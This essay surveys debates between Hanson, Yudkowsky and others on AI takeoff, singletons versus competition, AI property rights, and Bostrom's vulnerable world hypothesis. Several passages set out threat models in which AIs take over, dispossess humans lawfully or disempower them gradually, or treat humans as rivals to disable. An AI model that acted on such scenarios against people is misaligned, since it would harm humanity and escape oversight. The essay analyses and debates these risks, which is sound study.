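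In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) argues that Hanson's argument holds even for people who do no work. He asks why the other 49 states do not confiscate Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property, when they could amend the constitution and would win a war. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the more important reason is that a seizure would destroy confidence in property everywhere. He also points to the ruin of the Russian economy between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, seized crops from the peasants and banned private trade. But the Bolsheviks took property from the people who ran the farms and factories, so their failure is weak evidence of what would happen if AIs robbed a group that produced nothing.

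Assadi's colonial cases are more relevant. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and drove them from their lands. Assadi thinks this mistake hurt the United States, because other tribes found it harder to trust American offers and the fighting grew worse. But the harm was to relations with other tribes, and he does not suggest that white Americans came to fear for their own farms. He also thinks the colonists in Tasmania may have gained by taking everything, since the Tasmanians had very little technology and no authorities to negotiate with. In India, some royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. He concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appeared suddenly.

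These cases support Grace's warning about an obvious dividing line. They also cast some doubt on Hanson's claim that AIs would not endanger their own institutions, because settlers could take land from people across such a line and still trust their own courts.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Assadi proposes letting AIs own property so that they have a stake in the legal order, since an AI that owns nothing loses nothing when property rights collapse. An AI that earns wages can buy what it wants, and even one that cares only about paperclips might prefer buying them to risking a war. He admits that the plan fails if one AI outgrows everyone else, if AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules, or if they agree on rules that protect only AIs.

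He doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly. Modern AIs are neural networks whose workings are opaque even to the AIs themselves, so showing another AI the whole network may not prove that a promise is sincere. If two AIs built a third to enforce their agreement, one might hide a weakness in it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that AIs will redesign themselves to be easier to check. Better evidence about how well AIs can verify one another would help settle this part of the disagreement, regardless of a reader's feelings about central power.

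Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related legal argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They use game theory to show that, under present law, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by disabling or destroying the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both. Protecting AIs from needless harm, as the law protects some animals, would have little effect. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides could benefit from a long series of small deals. As Assadi notes, this assumes that AIs will want to buy human labor. Once they no longer do, people have only their property to protect them.

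In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommended strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations could then save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. Such contracts might become so central to the legal system that descendants would be afraid to break them. He admitted this would not work in every case, but thought it far easier and safer than Chalmers's ideal of proving that AIs and all the AIs they built would always have good values.

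One reader described how people might lose everything without anyone breaking a contract. He imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. They could pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive and charge market rates to anyone born later, and ten billion humans would have little basis to object. A burst of inflation could likewise wipe out old savings. Recent writers on gradual human disempowerment also worry that humans could lose control without a revolt.

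The speed of AIs makes it harder for humans to rely on lasting institutions. Yudkowsky had imagined em researchers running at 10,000 times human speed, and AIs that fast would experience a thousand years in about five weeks. A legal order could last far longer for them than the American constitution has lasted for us, yet protect a human retiree for only those five weeks.

### How much a small share is worth

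People who agreed about what law could do might still disagree about whether to rely on it. One reader told Hanson that solving the problem of values would give humanity everything, while keeping the peace would give it only a small share. Hanson answered that he saw almost no chance of getting everything that way. He preferred to build on law, trade and treaties, which had worked far better with powerful foreigners than attempts to change their values.

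Two people who agree on the probabilities can still choose different work because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that work on values has a 1 percent chance of securing the whole future for humanity, and work on law has a 50 percent chance of securing a thousandth of it. Someone who values the future in proportion to the human share will rate the work on values at 0.01 and the work on law at 0.0005, a twentieth as much. Someone who thinks a safe and comfortable life on the margins is nine-tenths as good as having everything will rate the work on law at 0.45.

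On 8 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson seemed to approve of a world in which AIs with arbitrary motives did most of the work and old laws protected people. Yudkowsky expected a different outcome, but recognized that feelings might affect his judgment and that others might suspect him of "emotional unwillingness" to accept Hanson's scenario.

Hanson later described fear of AI as a conflict between generations. A LessWrong post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, reprints his reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted to work out how to give AIs good goals before the world built more capable AIs. Hanson observed that descendants' values have long differed from their ancestors', and that faster change means people live to see more of this. He compared those who would stop it by controlling everything that affects values to political totalitarians, and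 was wary of the power they would need. One commenter replied that human generations do not usually have both the ability and the desire to exterminate their parents, and that if Hanson thought AIs would not differ from people so drastically, the disagreement was once again about facts.

But Hanson also cared less than many people about whether biological humans survived. Econlib (2016) published his scores for several futures on a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gave a 2 to a future in which humans continued without AI until they died out naturally, and a 5 to one in which they reached the age of ems, and so had a decent chance of going further. If biological humans died out a year after that, the score fell only to 4.9. The ems he had in mind would be copies of human minds, and he insisted that his personal values had no bearing on the quality of his book about them, which was a work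 of forecasting. Still, someone who subtracts only a tenth of a point for the end of biological humanity can be much calmer about whether the law will protect it.

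## December 2008: what each man would do if the other's forecast were right

Hanson trusted law to protect people partly because he expected that no single AI would outgrow all the others. Yudkowsky twice asked him to set that forecast aside, in a post of 30 November and again on 15 December. Hanson's answers could show how much of his wariness about singletons depended on the forecast. Yudkowsky also said what he would want if no foom came. The volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky contains most of their exchange.

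### The line of retreat

Yudkowsky used "line of retreat" to mean a plan for what to do if an unwelcome claim turns out to be true. Someone with such a plan can weigh the evidence more calmly, because accepting the claim no longer means giving up all hope.

In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky guessed why Hanson might have no plan in case Yudkowsky's forecast was right. Hanson might believe that every superintelligence would be roughly selfish and that only the gains from trade would stop it from killing everybody else. On that view, an AI that could take over would not need to trade, so accepting Yudkowsky's forecast would mean accepting that everything of value was doomed. Yudkowsky suggested that they might first discuss whether a Friendly AI was reasonable to attempt.

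Hanson replied that he wasn't assuming that a friendly AI was impossible, though he wanted a clearer idea of what "friendly" meant. In a separate comment, he said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win or, if that was impossible, to help those who most shared his values win.

Yudkowsky thought this was not much of a retreat. He compared it to a believer who, trying to imagine life without God, can say only that he would ignore the void in his heart. He expected Hanson to start looking for ways to avoid a war if he really came to believe in large, local jumps in ability. Hanson might, for example, call for regulations that slowed AI in favor of enhancing human intelligence, though Yudkowsky wasn't recommending this. He wanted Hanson to name anything that would separate a fast takeoff from a moral catastrophe.

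Hanson then wrote that, given those assumptions, he "might well join your coalition". Earlier in the same comment, he had called the plan for an AI to take over the world a declaration of total war.

Hanson's shift from fighting for his own side to joining Yudkowsky's was smaller than it looks, because his two replies answered different questions. Yudkowsky had asked about a technology that lets one party take over. Hanson's first reply was about total war, which he had been treating as the same thing since the day before. Once he took the question as Yudkowsky meant it, he was willing to cooperate.

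Hanson had already taken this position in *Stuck In Throat*, a 30 November post that tried to restate Yudkowsky's view. In his summary, a stupid AI quietly improves itself for a while, then goes from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. Nobody can contain it, and nobody knows its aims without having carefully proved them. If people cannot prevent everyone else from trying to build an AI, the only reasonable strategy is to try to be first with one whose aims are known and well chosen.

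Hanson did not dispute that last step, but he had factual doubts about the steps before it. He found it hardest to accept a growth rate that might double an AI's ability in an hour. At that speed, rival teams could not catch up and no one could react in time. He also doubted that a single measure of smartness could describe very different AIs. He wondered whether the makers could slow an AI down near human level and see what it wanted, and whether ems, thinking faster than people, could keep track of it.

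Hanson agreed only on the condition that nobody could prevent the other attempts. He returned to this condition on 7 December, writing that Yudkowsky should push ahead anyway if he were sure, but that most of the urgency arose because most of the world disagreed with him. If other people agreed, Hanson argued, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons. So even on Yudkowsky's forecast, Hanson thought racing to be first made sense only if the rest of the world could not be persuaded.

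### What Yudkowsky would want without a foom

Yudkowsky had written in the post that if minds could not improve themselves fast enough to take over, he would try to get uploaded people to set up a constitution with a central authority. There would still be a singleton, but people would have built it deliberately and would vote on what it did.

Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion under either forecast, but for different reasons. If a foom was coming, he thought somebody would end up in charge whatever anyone did, and it had better be a carefully built AI. Without a foom, nobody had to be in charge, but he thought competition would waste most of the universe. Keeping a conclusion while changing the reason for it can be a sign that the preference came first. It is a weak sign here, because he gave both reasons in the same post and a person can consistently believe both that a ruler is coming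 and that the world needs one.

Yudkowsky described his fallback differently in the comments. He wrote that if he believed a fast takeoff was impossible, he would work on enhancing human intelligence, on uploading or on AI that does not take off. He would also do more to promote cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them later. None of these requires a world authority. He may have thought of the constitution as a later job, to be finished before the first colonists left, but it was not the first thing he mentioned when he imagined no longer expecting a fast takeoff.

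### The ring of power

On 15 December, in *Not Taking Over the World*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do, if somebody handed him unlimited power, to avoid taking over the world.

Yudkowsky argued that unlimited power removes the usual excuses. Someone who has it has no enemies to fear, so he can't claim that he must watch or restrain people. He can't claim that any AI will pursue its own interests and trade with humanity, because he could build one that had no feelings or interests and simply gave people things. He also can't claim that the law must treat everyone alike, because he could protect everyone's rights except those of one deranged man who wants to spend all day giving himself electric shocks. Doing nothing is a choice too, since it leaves people sick and poor. Yudkowsky would respect someone who did nothing for fear of destroying the world, but he thought there were better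 uses for the power.

Hanson answered with a story in which a dozen people stand around a pedestal that holds a ring that makes its owner all-powerful. He said he would grab the ring if he believed that the group could not make a deal, that someone else was about to grab it, and that he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he got there. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully, decide whom to ask for advice, and listen to it. He added that people would overestimate the story's likelihood because it was very dramatic.

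Yudkowsky objected that his question assumed Hanson already had the ring. He thought Hanson must have some opinion about what to do with it, since he seemed dissatisfied with Yudkowsky's plan. Hanson said he had not meant to express dissatisfaction. He approved of Yudkowsky's work and agreed that someone should do it even if the chance of needing it was rather small. His only objection was that if enough people overrated that chance, they would neglect other important scenarios. He thought much the same about global warming, which he considered real and worth attention but a distraction from other future issues.

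This is much milder than what he wrote in the previous two weeks, when he called the plan's outcome a God to rule everybody and said that many people would see the attempt as an act of war. He may have meant the remark about war only as a prediction of how others would react. But a reader could hardly have guessed that he had no objection to the plan itself.

Yudkowsky asked again, this time supposing that Tyler Cowen, an economist at Hanson's university, had acquired the ring and wanted advice. Hanson said he would tell Cowen "no sudden moves" and to think very carefully before doing anything. He also asked whether they could wait to think about the problem until it arose, since it seemed unlikely and working out an answer in advance would take a lot of effort.

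A person with a ring can wait before using it, but if Yudkowsky is right about foom, the builders of a superintelligence can't wait in the same way, because they have to settle its goals before it becomes powerful. They could still tell it to find out what people would want if they were better informed before doing much else, which is roughly the purpose of coherent extrapolated volition. Hanson's intention to think hard and take advice is closer to Yudkowsky's plan than the tone of their exchange suggests.

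One reader pointed out that about 100 people die every minute, so spending a year on careful thought would mean about 53 million deaths. Another replied much later that this was practically nothing compared with the number of future people whose lives were at stake.

Hanson's story allows for a deal but not for getting rid of the ring. One reader would rather have destroyed it or divided it into small pieces than let anyone wear it, including Yudkowsky. Another would have used the power to set up many states, each with its own constitution and with land and resources in proportion to the number of people who chose to live there. A few universal rules would override state laws. A singleton would have to enforce those rules, but the states would compete for citizens over nearly everything else. This arrangement could provide much of what Yudkowsky wanted from a central power and much of what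 Hanson wanted from competition.

### When an attempt is worth its risks

A calculation with invented figures shows what these answers can reveal. It scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Let p be the chance that some project can take over the world, q the value of the result if a careful project takes over, and d the value if a careless one does. Let c be the value of continued competition, and w the value lost to the conflict that people provoke by trying to take over. Assume that if a careful project tries, it will get there before the careless ones.

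If no careful project tries, the expected value is

pd + (1 − p)c.

If one does try, it is

pq + (1 − p)c − w.

Trying therefore pays when

p(q − d) > w.

With q = 0.3, d = 0.05 and w = 0.02, the threshold is p = 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08. That lies between Hanson's estimate of under 1 percent and the 10 percent or more he attributed to Yudkowsky, so on these figures Hanson should oppose the attempt and Yudkowsky should support it.

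The harm w depends on what people do. A project that announces its plan to take over the world may alarm powerful rivals, but a few researchers who study how to give an AI good goals will alarm hardly anyone. If w is 0.001, the threshold falls to 0.4 percent, and a person who puts the chance of a takeover at half a percent should approve of the research. This may be how Hanson could support Yudkowsky's research while objecting to announcing a plan to take over the world.

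A careful project also has to be much better than a careless one. If q is only 0.1, the threshold rises to 40 percent. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to build a Friendly AI, which is another reason he needed a high estimate of p.

The value of competition, c, cancels out. If nobody can take over, competition continues whether or not anyone tried, and if somebody can, it ends either way. Hanson's answer to Yudkowsky's question about the line of retreat therefore could not show how much he liked competition. Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that p was close to 1, and in that case people have the same reason to help the careful project whether they love competition or hate it. A refusal would have been strong evidence that something besides the forecast kept Hanson from supporting the project, but his agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing else did.

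The value of competition matters when people can choose whether to have a singleton at all. Suppose that the chance of a takeover is 10 percent if careful people hold back, and that a careful project, by trying, would raise it to 30 percent and be sure to come first. Keeping the other figures, the gain from trying is

(0.3 × 0.3) − (0.1 × 0.05) − 0.2c − 0.02 = 0.065 − 0.2c.

Someone who rates competition at 0.1 gains 0.045 by trying, and someone who rates it at 0.5 loses 0.035. They give opposite advice even though they agree about the takeoff. They might rate competition differently because of their forecasts of what competitors would do to one another, their values or their temperaments.

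Without a foom, people could choose, and Yudkowsky's fallback was to choose a central authority. Hanson came closest to stating his own choice when he granted that people might want a singleton if they could pick the sort, but he did not say whether he would want one himself. We learn more from the two exchanges about Yudkowsky's preference than about Hanson's, although Yudkowsky was asking most of the questions.

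### Why disagreement cast doubt on motives

Yudkowsky had opened *Singletons Rule OK* by asking how two people who try to be rational and know Aumann's agreement theorem can keep disagreeing. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same assumptions and have common knowledge of each other's opinions must agree. Common knowledge means that each knows what the other thinks, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

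*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who have each glimpsed a car speeding away. Suppose it is common knowledge between them that John thinks the car is five years old and Mary thinks it is three. Many situations could have produced these opinions. John may have had an unusually clear view, or he may know a lot about cars, but in every situation he has a good reason to say five. Someone who knew only that one of these situations was real should therefore say five. By the same reasoning about Mary, that person should say three. No one can reach both answers from one set of assumptions, so John and Mary cannot have common knowledge of this disagreement if they share their starting assumptions and reason well.

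The argument applies to any dispute in which people agree on what would be true in each possible world but disagree about which world is real. That includes disputes about the chance of a foom, and even moral disputes if the people arguing believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers.

People can escape the conclusion by starting from different assumptions. Cowen and Hanson thought that most people do, usually by assuming that they reason better than others. They cited a survey in which 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Because people disapprove of this habit in others, Cowen and Hanson tentatively concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest, usually through self-deception. They thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on the paper.

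Both men took seriously a theory by which their lasting disagreement suggested a fault in at least one of them. Yudkowsky worked through the problem on 10 December in *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, using a coin toss as his example. A man has evidence that makes him 80 percent sure a coin landed heads, or odds of 4 to 1. He tells a friend, who has separate evidence, and she says she now puts heads at 25 percent, or 1 to 3. If she gave his evidence its full weight, her own evidence must favor tails by 12 to 1, and he should move to 25 percent as well.

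But she may think that he overrates his evidence and count it as only 2 to 1. Her evidence then favors tails by 6 to 1. If he still trusts his original figure, the combined odds of heads are 4 to 6, and he should say 40 percent. (Yudkowsky's post gives 57 percent at this step, which seems to be a slip.) The gap between 25 and 40 percent comes entirely from how much each of them trusts his judgment.

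To resolve their disagreement, Hanson and Yudkowsky would have to argue about trustworthiness. Yudkowsky doubted that this ever works, because people know their own minds from the inside and have motives to be overconfident. People can always say that their opponent's arguments are plainly flawed, or that their opponent has ignored their arguments or trusts himself too much. Yudkowsky noted that creationists use all of these claims to justify disagreeing with scientists.

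Hanson had similar doubts about theories of an opponent's bias. Econlib (2007) quoted him as saying that each side in a controversy needs such a theory, because observers would otherwise wonder why they should take its side when reasonable people disagree. He complained that people are not critical enough of these theories. *In bias, meta is max* (Hanson 2008) cited a review in *Science* reporting that people who know more about bias become more willing to blame a disagreement on the other side's biases, a tendency that readers of the blog Overcoming Bias had reason to worry about.

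### What each man suspected in the other

Both men still offered diagnoses of their disagreement. Yudkowsky wrote that his and Hanson's emotional commitments seemed almost opposite, then tried to explain the difference in *True Sources of Disagreement*, posted on 8 December.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's view had a distinctly economic flavor. He was most struck that Hanson's models were full of agents that behave like people but cost less to make. He wanted to look inside those agents and ask what happens when somebody enlarges their brains, redesigns their software or speeds them up. He wrote that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred could do in a century.

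Yudkowsky also wondered whether Hanson's stated objection, a distrust of "unvetted abstractions" (concepts nobody has tested against experience), was his real one. He compared two models. In his own, the researchers who improve computers run on the computers they are improving. He wrote this as dy/dt = eʸ, where y is computing power and t is time. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), rises to infinity at time C, though he did not claim that real growth would go that far. Hanson's model, in a paper on economic growth and machine intelligence, was an early attempt to explain how computer-based workers would change the pace of improvement in computers.

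Yudkowsky expected most economists to reject both results, and he thought experience supported his own assumptions at least as well as Hanson's. If Yudkowsky was right, Hanson may have held Yudkowsky's model to a stricter standard than his own because he disliked Yudkowsky's conclusion. That would be evidence that temperament influenced Hanson's judgment.

Hanson answered that thousands of specialists had spent decades testing models of growth and were best placed to judge. This did not persuade Yudkowsky, because all their experience was with humans. But Hanson had also objected, without relying on anyone's credentials, that in real economies dozens of things speed one another up, and the result is usually steady exponential growth. A model that includes only two of them and ignores diminishing returns can easily produce explosive growth. This is a reasonable ground for doubting Yudkowsky's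 equation, whatever the political consequences.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed who could referee their dispute. Yudkowsky suggested James Miller, and Hanson preferred his colleague Garrett Jones, who specialized in intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson and Jones had already discussed the issue. He said he didn't cite the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman in support of his own views because he had influenced Cheeseman too much for Cheeseman to be an unbiased judge. Jones had seen Hanson's paper and liked it.

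Hanson explained the disagreement that month in *Distrusting Drama*. He accepted that "disagreement is disrespect", so disagreeing with Yudkowsky meant distrusting something about Yudkowsky's rationality. He wrote that one might doubt a dramatic claim because the speaker may gain by lying, be out of his mind, have been careless with the evidence, or be too fond of loose new concepts he invented himself. Hanson suspected Yudkowsky of the last. He added that agreeing more with Yudkowsky would mean agreeing less with other experts, and that knowing Yudkowsky socially was no reason to do so.

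Hanson declined to list the features that made Yudkowsky's claims dramatic unless somebody asked, because it seemed impolite. Yudkowsky replied that there was little need, since they both knew what his temptations were. A reader named Hal argued that if Friendly AI determined whether the future was like heaven or hell, and Yudkowsky had done the most work on it, then by his own theory Yudkowsky was the most important person in the world. Hal thought this must be a powerful source of bias. Another reader answered that there was nothing to suspect if Yudkowsky had concluded that the problem was the most pressing one before he put himself in the middle of it.

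Hanson's suspicion of dramatic forecasts is not political in itself, and should also apply to a prediction that free trade would bring paradise within a week. In practice it may favor decentralized futures, because a story in which one team decides the outcome is more dramatic than one in which millions of firms each have a small influence. Yudkowsky complained that, on a blog whose readers distrusted drama, opponents made his scenario look bad by making it sound dramatic. Hanson's biblical retelling of the plan is a fair example.

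### What readers suspected

Carl Shulman tried to trace the dispute to the two men's values. He noticed that Hanson objected to minds that are happy to serve others, calling them zombies, but seemed less troubled by minds obsessed with making more copies of themselves. Someone who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible has no clear reason to favor either kind.

Shulman also thought that Hanson cared more about total future welfare and Yudkowsky more about the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that a singleton limits the population to 10 billion people with a welfare of 10 each, while competition produces a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. Competition then produces ten times the total welfare but a tenth of the average. People who agreed on these numbers could still prefer different futures, even if they had no feelings about central power.

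Shulman also saw a difference in how firmly the two men held their moral views. Hanson seemed committed to satisfying preferences, while Yudkowsky expected that he might change his mind if he knew more and thought longer. Shulman argued that moral uncertainty supports a singleton, because a singleton can dissolve itself but nobody can recall a wave of colonists. That argument requires a singleton willing to dissolve itself, and a bad one could keep power permanently, as Bostrom had warned. People who are unsure of their values therefore also have a reason to avoid a singleton they cannot trust.

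Hanson said he had not been trying to lay out a moral position. He had expressed "mild horror" at encouraging total war and had expected others to share it, wrongly, it seemed. Shulman replied that they did share it, but that accurate discussion had benefits too.

James Miller thought the two men might be talking about different periods, Hanson about the years after ems arrive and Yudkowsky about the time just before and after an intelligence explosion. If a long gap separated these periods, both men could be right. That would explain some of their disagreement without involving temperament, but Yudkowsky's objections to competition in space would remain.

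Other readers blamed economics. One suggested that economists associate competition with good results because they are used to competitors whose ambitions are tempered by families, reputations and ordinary feelings. Economists then, in this reader's view, look for arguments that the results will still be good without those restraints. Another said that economists would need serious retraining if competition disappeared, and that Hanson was keener on competition than most.

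Hanson's habit of treating AIs as workers and firms gives some support to the idea that he learned to love competition from his profession. But economists study the waste competition can cause as well as the benefits of trade, and Hanson had himself written the model, which Yudkowsky relied on, in which competing colonists burn up the resources of space. He would have been unlikely to describe one of competition's worst possible results if he had simply been taught to love it.

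Yudkowsky described himself as strongly individualistic, which makes it equally hard to explain his position as a fondness for authority. He also cited research finding that people are happier when they steer their own lives. A reader named Chris, who said he was not speaking for Hanson, expressed the clearest fear of central power in the discussion. He called fear of government perhaps his only phobia and said he had tried to find a line of retreat but could not. He preferred contending powers, even with "lots of incidental casualties", to any singleton he could think of, because they would at least leave a chance of periods of shared control among several centers.

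Unlike Hanson, Chris refused, citing Lord Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Majority control did not reassure him, since voters can rush into disaster, and somebody would have to write the first constitution and then turn down the chance to be king. He expected that a tyrant would eventually seize control of any singleton, and that nobody could then restore freedom.

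Yudkowsky answered that Acton's rule was about humans. He admitted that it was not simple to build a Friendly AI or to trust the people who set it up. But once they had succeeded, he thought, keeping human corruption out of the machine would be as easy as not growing pizza on a palm tree. That reply defends the singleton he expected to need if there was a foom, but not the one he would have wanted otherwise, because uploaded people with human minds would write that singleton's constitution and vote under it.

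## 2011 to 2022: the same division over competition and world government

In 2008 Yudkowsky said he would want a central authority even if there were no foom, and Hanson left his choice open. The two then held one more debate about takeoff. In the years that followed, Hanson and several other writers argued about competition and world government without assuming that one AI would suddenly outgrow the rest.

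### The debate at Jane Street

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. As Hanson remembered it, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. Yudkowsky summarized the choice as "highly centralized" against "highly decentralized" and argued for the centralized side.

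In the transcript *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky described a "brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team adds a few insights of its own to published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. He guessed that the field still needed about ten big insights into intelligence, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He pointed out that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people but can't contribute to any branch of science, so a modest difference in design could decide who can compete at all.

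Hanson still thought, as in 2008, that AIs would improve mainly by accumulating content, and he compared a mind to New York. Someone could lay out a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's strength comes from the thousands of particular things people do in it.

Hanson also discussed three precedents, adding the rise of humans to the two revolutions named in the motion. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking land, and half from their neighbors copying them. The Industrial Revolution gave northern Europe a large lead, but Europeans needed trading partners, and other people could copy them. First movers did best where nobody could imitate them. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects of the time borrowed little code, much as species don't share genes. Hanson expected that to change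 once AI became an industry with suppliers and standards. He said Silicon Valley firms accept that their secrets will leak because they gain from other firms' leaks. Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency spends more on secrecy and succeeds.

A questioner got Hanson and Yudkowsky to agree that, if everything else moves at the same speed, the faster AI goes from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability, the more likely a single winner becomes.

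They said little about which outcome they wanted. Yudkowsky remarked that he would "prefer more secrecy generally", because it favored local concentrations of intelligence and made him feel slightly better about the outcome. His forecast partly explains this preference, since someone who expects one project to win has reason to hope that a careful project can protect its lead. But secrecy would protect a careless leader too, so to prefer it in general he also had to think that a race with few serious contenders was safer than one with many. He didn't expect governments to be among those contenders, and said he was not very afraid of the government, which had been tremendously bad at basic AI research.

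Hanson thought a nation in a total war should keep a military technology to itself, but he thought people too often reason this way in peacetime, when they would gain more by sharing. As in 2008, he approved of Yudkowsky's work and described their dispute as one about probability.

Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterward, 32 voted for it and 33 against. The share of votes for centralization fell only from 53 to 49 percent, a smaller change than the drop in total votes from 85 to 65. Hanson wrote a few days later that he had "won", but that this probably meant little because contrarians usually win such debates.

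In his closing remarks, Yudkowsky briefly returned to a worry he and Hanson had not had time to discuss, that many AIs rising together could still leave humans behind.

### Futures that nobody chooses

Competition can produce a bad future without any single winner. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander described how competitors sacrifice whatever does not help them win. Suppose ten shops all close on Sundays. One opens and takes customers from the rest, so the others open too. Each shop ends up with the same share of the trade as before, but the shopkeepers have lost their day off. Even if they all prefer the old arrangement, none can return to it alone without losing customers. Hanson's interstellar colonists face the same kind of problem when they race to burn up the cosmic commons, even if none of them wanted the race.

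Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an "evolutionary future", meaning one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The definition excludes competition that people set up for a purpose, such as elections or a market with rules, and it leaves open whether the result is bad. Assadi names Hanson in particular among the few writers who had examined such futures at length. Hanson, a critic of world government, had therefore supplied much of the material for the argument in its favor.

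His main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Nobody could have asked humanity as a whole whether to adopt farming, and Assadi doubts that most people would have agreed.

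He thinks modern life may lead people to underrate this danger. Many countries can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage because incomes are far above subsistence. Technology also changes so quickly that the institutions best suited to one level of it have little time to displace the others. If growth eventually stops, populations could rise until people are poor again, and the best-suited institutions would have enough time to displace the rest.

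In an evolutionary future, a set of practices could become so advantageous that nobody can ever give them up. Or competition could change what people and machines value, so that anyone who later gets to choose the future will choose with altered values. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them do their jobs.

### Three ways out

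Assadi identifies three conditions that might prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that help one competitor but harm society as a whole. Separate powers could coordinate well enough to do the same. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that a group could survive while ignoring its competitors, as hunter-gatherers did in the Andaman Islands before farming peoples could reach them by ship.

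Coordination without a ruler sometimes works very well. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licenses and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. They drew lots for the first day, then moved one spot along each day, so everybody got a turn at the best spots. They themselves watched for cheating and needed no outside authority.

Treaties are harder to enforce between powers that distrust one another. Some futurists hope that rivals could build machines together to enforce them, but Assadi gives a reason for doubt. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software that looked honest but secretly cheated when checking dismantled nuclear warheads. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead. A country could have used it to claim credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

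If an evolutionary future is certain unless one of the three conditions holds, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defense, given neither of the others).

Assadi gives no estimate, but he writes that it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future, and the formula shows why. A fairly optimistic person might give each condition a 70 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones fail. The chance that all three fail is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. Getting it below 1 percent would require a chance of nearly 80 percent for each condition. These figures assume that people survive and that no uncontrolled AI seizes power first. The formula also leaves out how long a solution must last. Assadi points out that a world government could rule for a million years, then break up and leave most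 of the future to competition.

A world government also does not require a foom, so Hanson's denial that one AI would suddenly pull ahead did not rule out a singleton. By Assadi's figures, industrialization took Britain from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from 15 percent to, say, 95 percent. That seems too high, because a country that started at 15 percent and outgrew everyone else by the same factor as Britain did would reach about 75 percent. That might still be enough for conquest, unless the others had nuclear weapons.

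### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's argument for stronger government concerns destruction more than the slow loss of values. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which circulated in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2019, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* explains that a white ball is a technology that greatly improves human welfare, and a black ball is one that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". If one ball in a thousand is black, a civilization that draws a thousand balls has about a 37 percent chance of surviving.

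The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have little ability to prevent crimes, the world has little ability to govern itself as a whole, and people's motives vary so much that some people will use almost any weapon.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have tried to ban physics research or confiscate all the glass. With other black balls, states would have more incentive than individuals to cause the damage. For example, a technology could make a surprise nuclear attack safe for the attacker, or global warming could have been far worse while every country still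 gained from its own emissions. A civilization might also destroy itself by accident, as ours would have if a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and scientists had overlooked this before the first test.

Bostrom proposes two remedies, extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Each could deal with some of these dangers alone, but others would need both. More limited measures might help, but he thinks they would protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time. One reader, commenting in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, doubted that this required a global police state, arguing that so few companies make computers and phones that the United States could secretly monitor all research that uses computers. That would avoid a world government but do little to reassure people who fear central power.

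Bostrom wrote that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable, a view that a committed individualist could accept. He did not claim that the hypothesis is true. A reader quoted the passage in the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) first objected that Bostrom said almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government. Bostrom's reason was that people already knew them. Hanson thought that anyone who looked for new benefits of government in strange future cases should look for new drawbacks there too.

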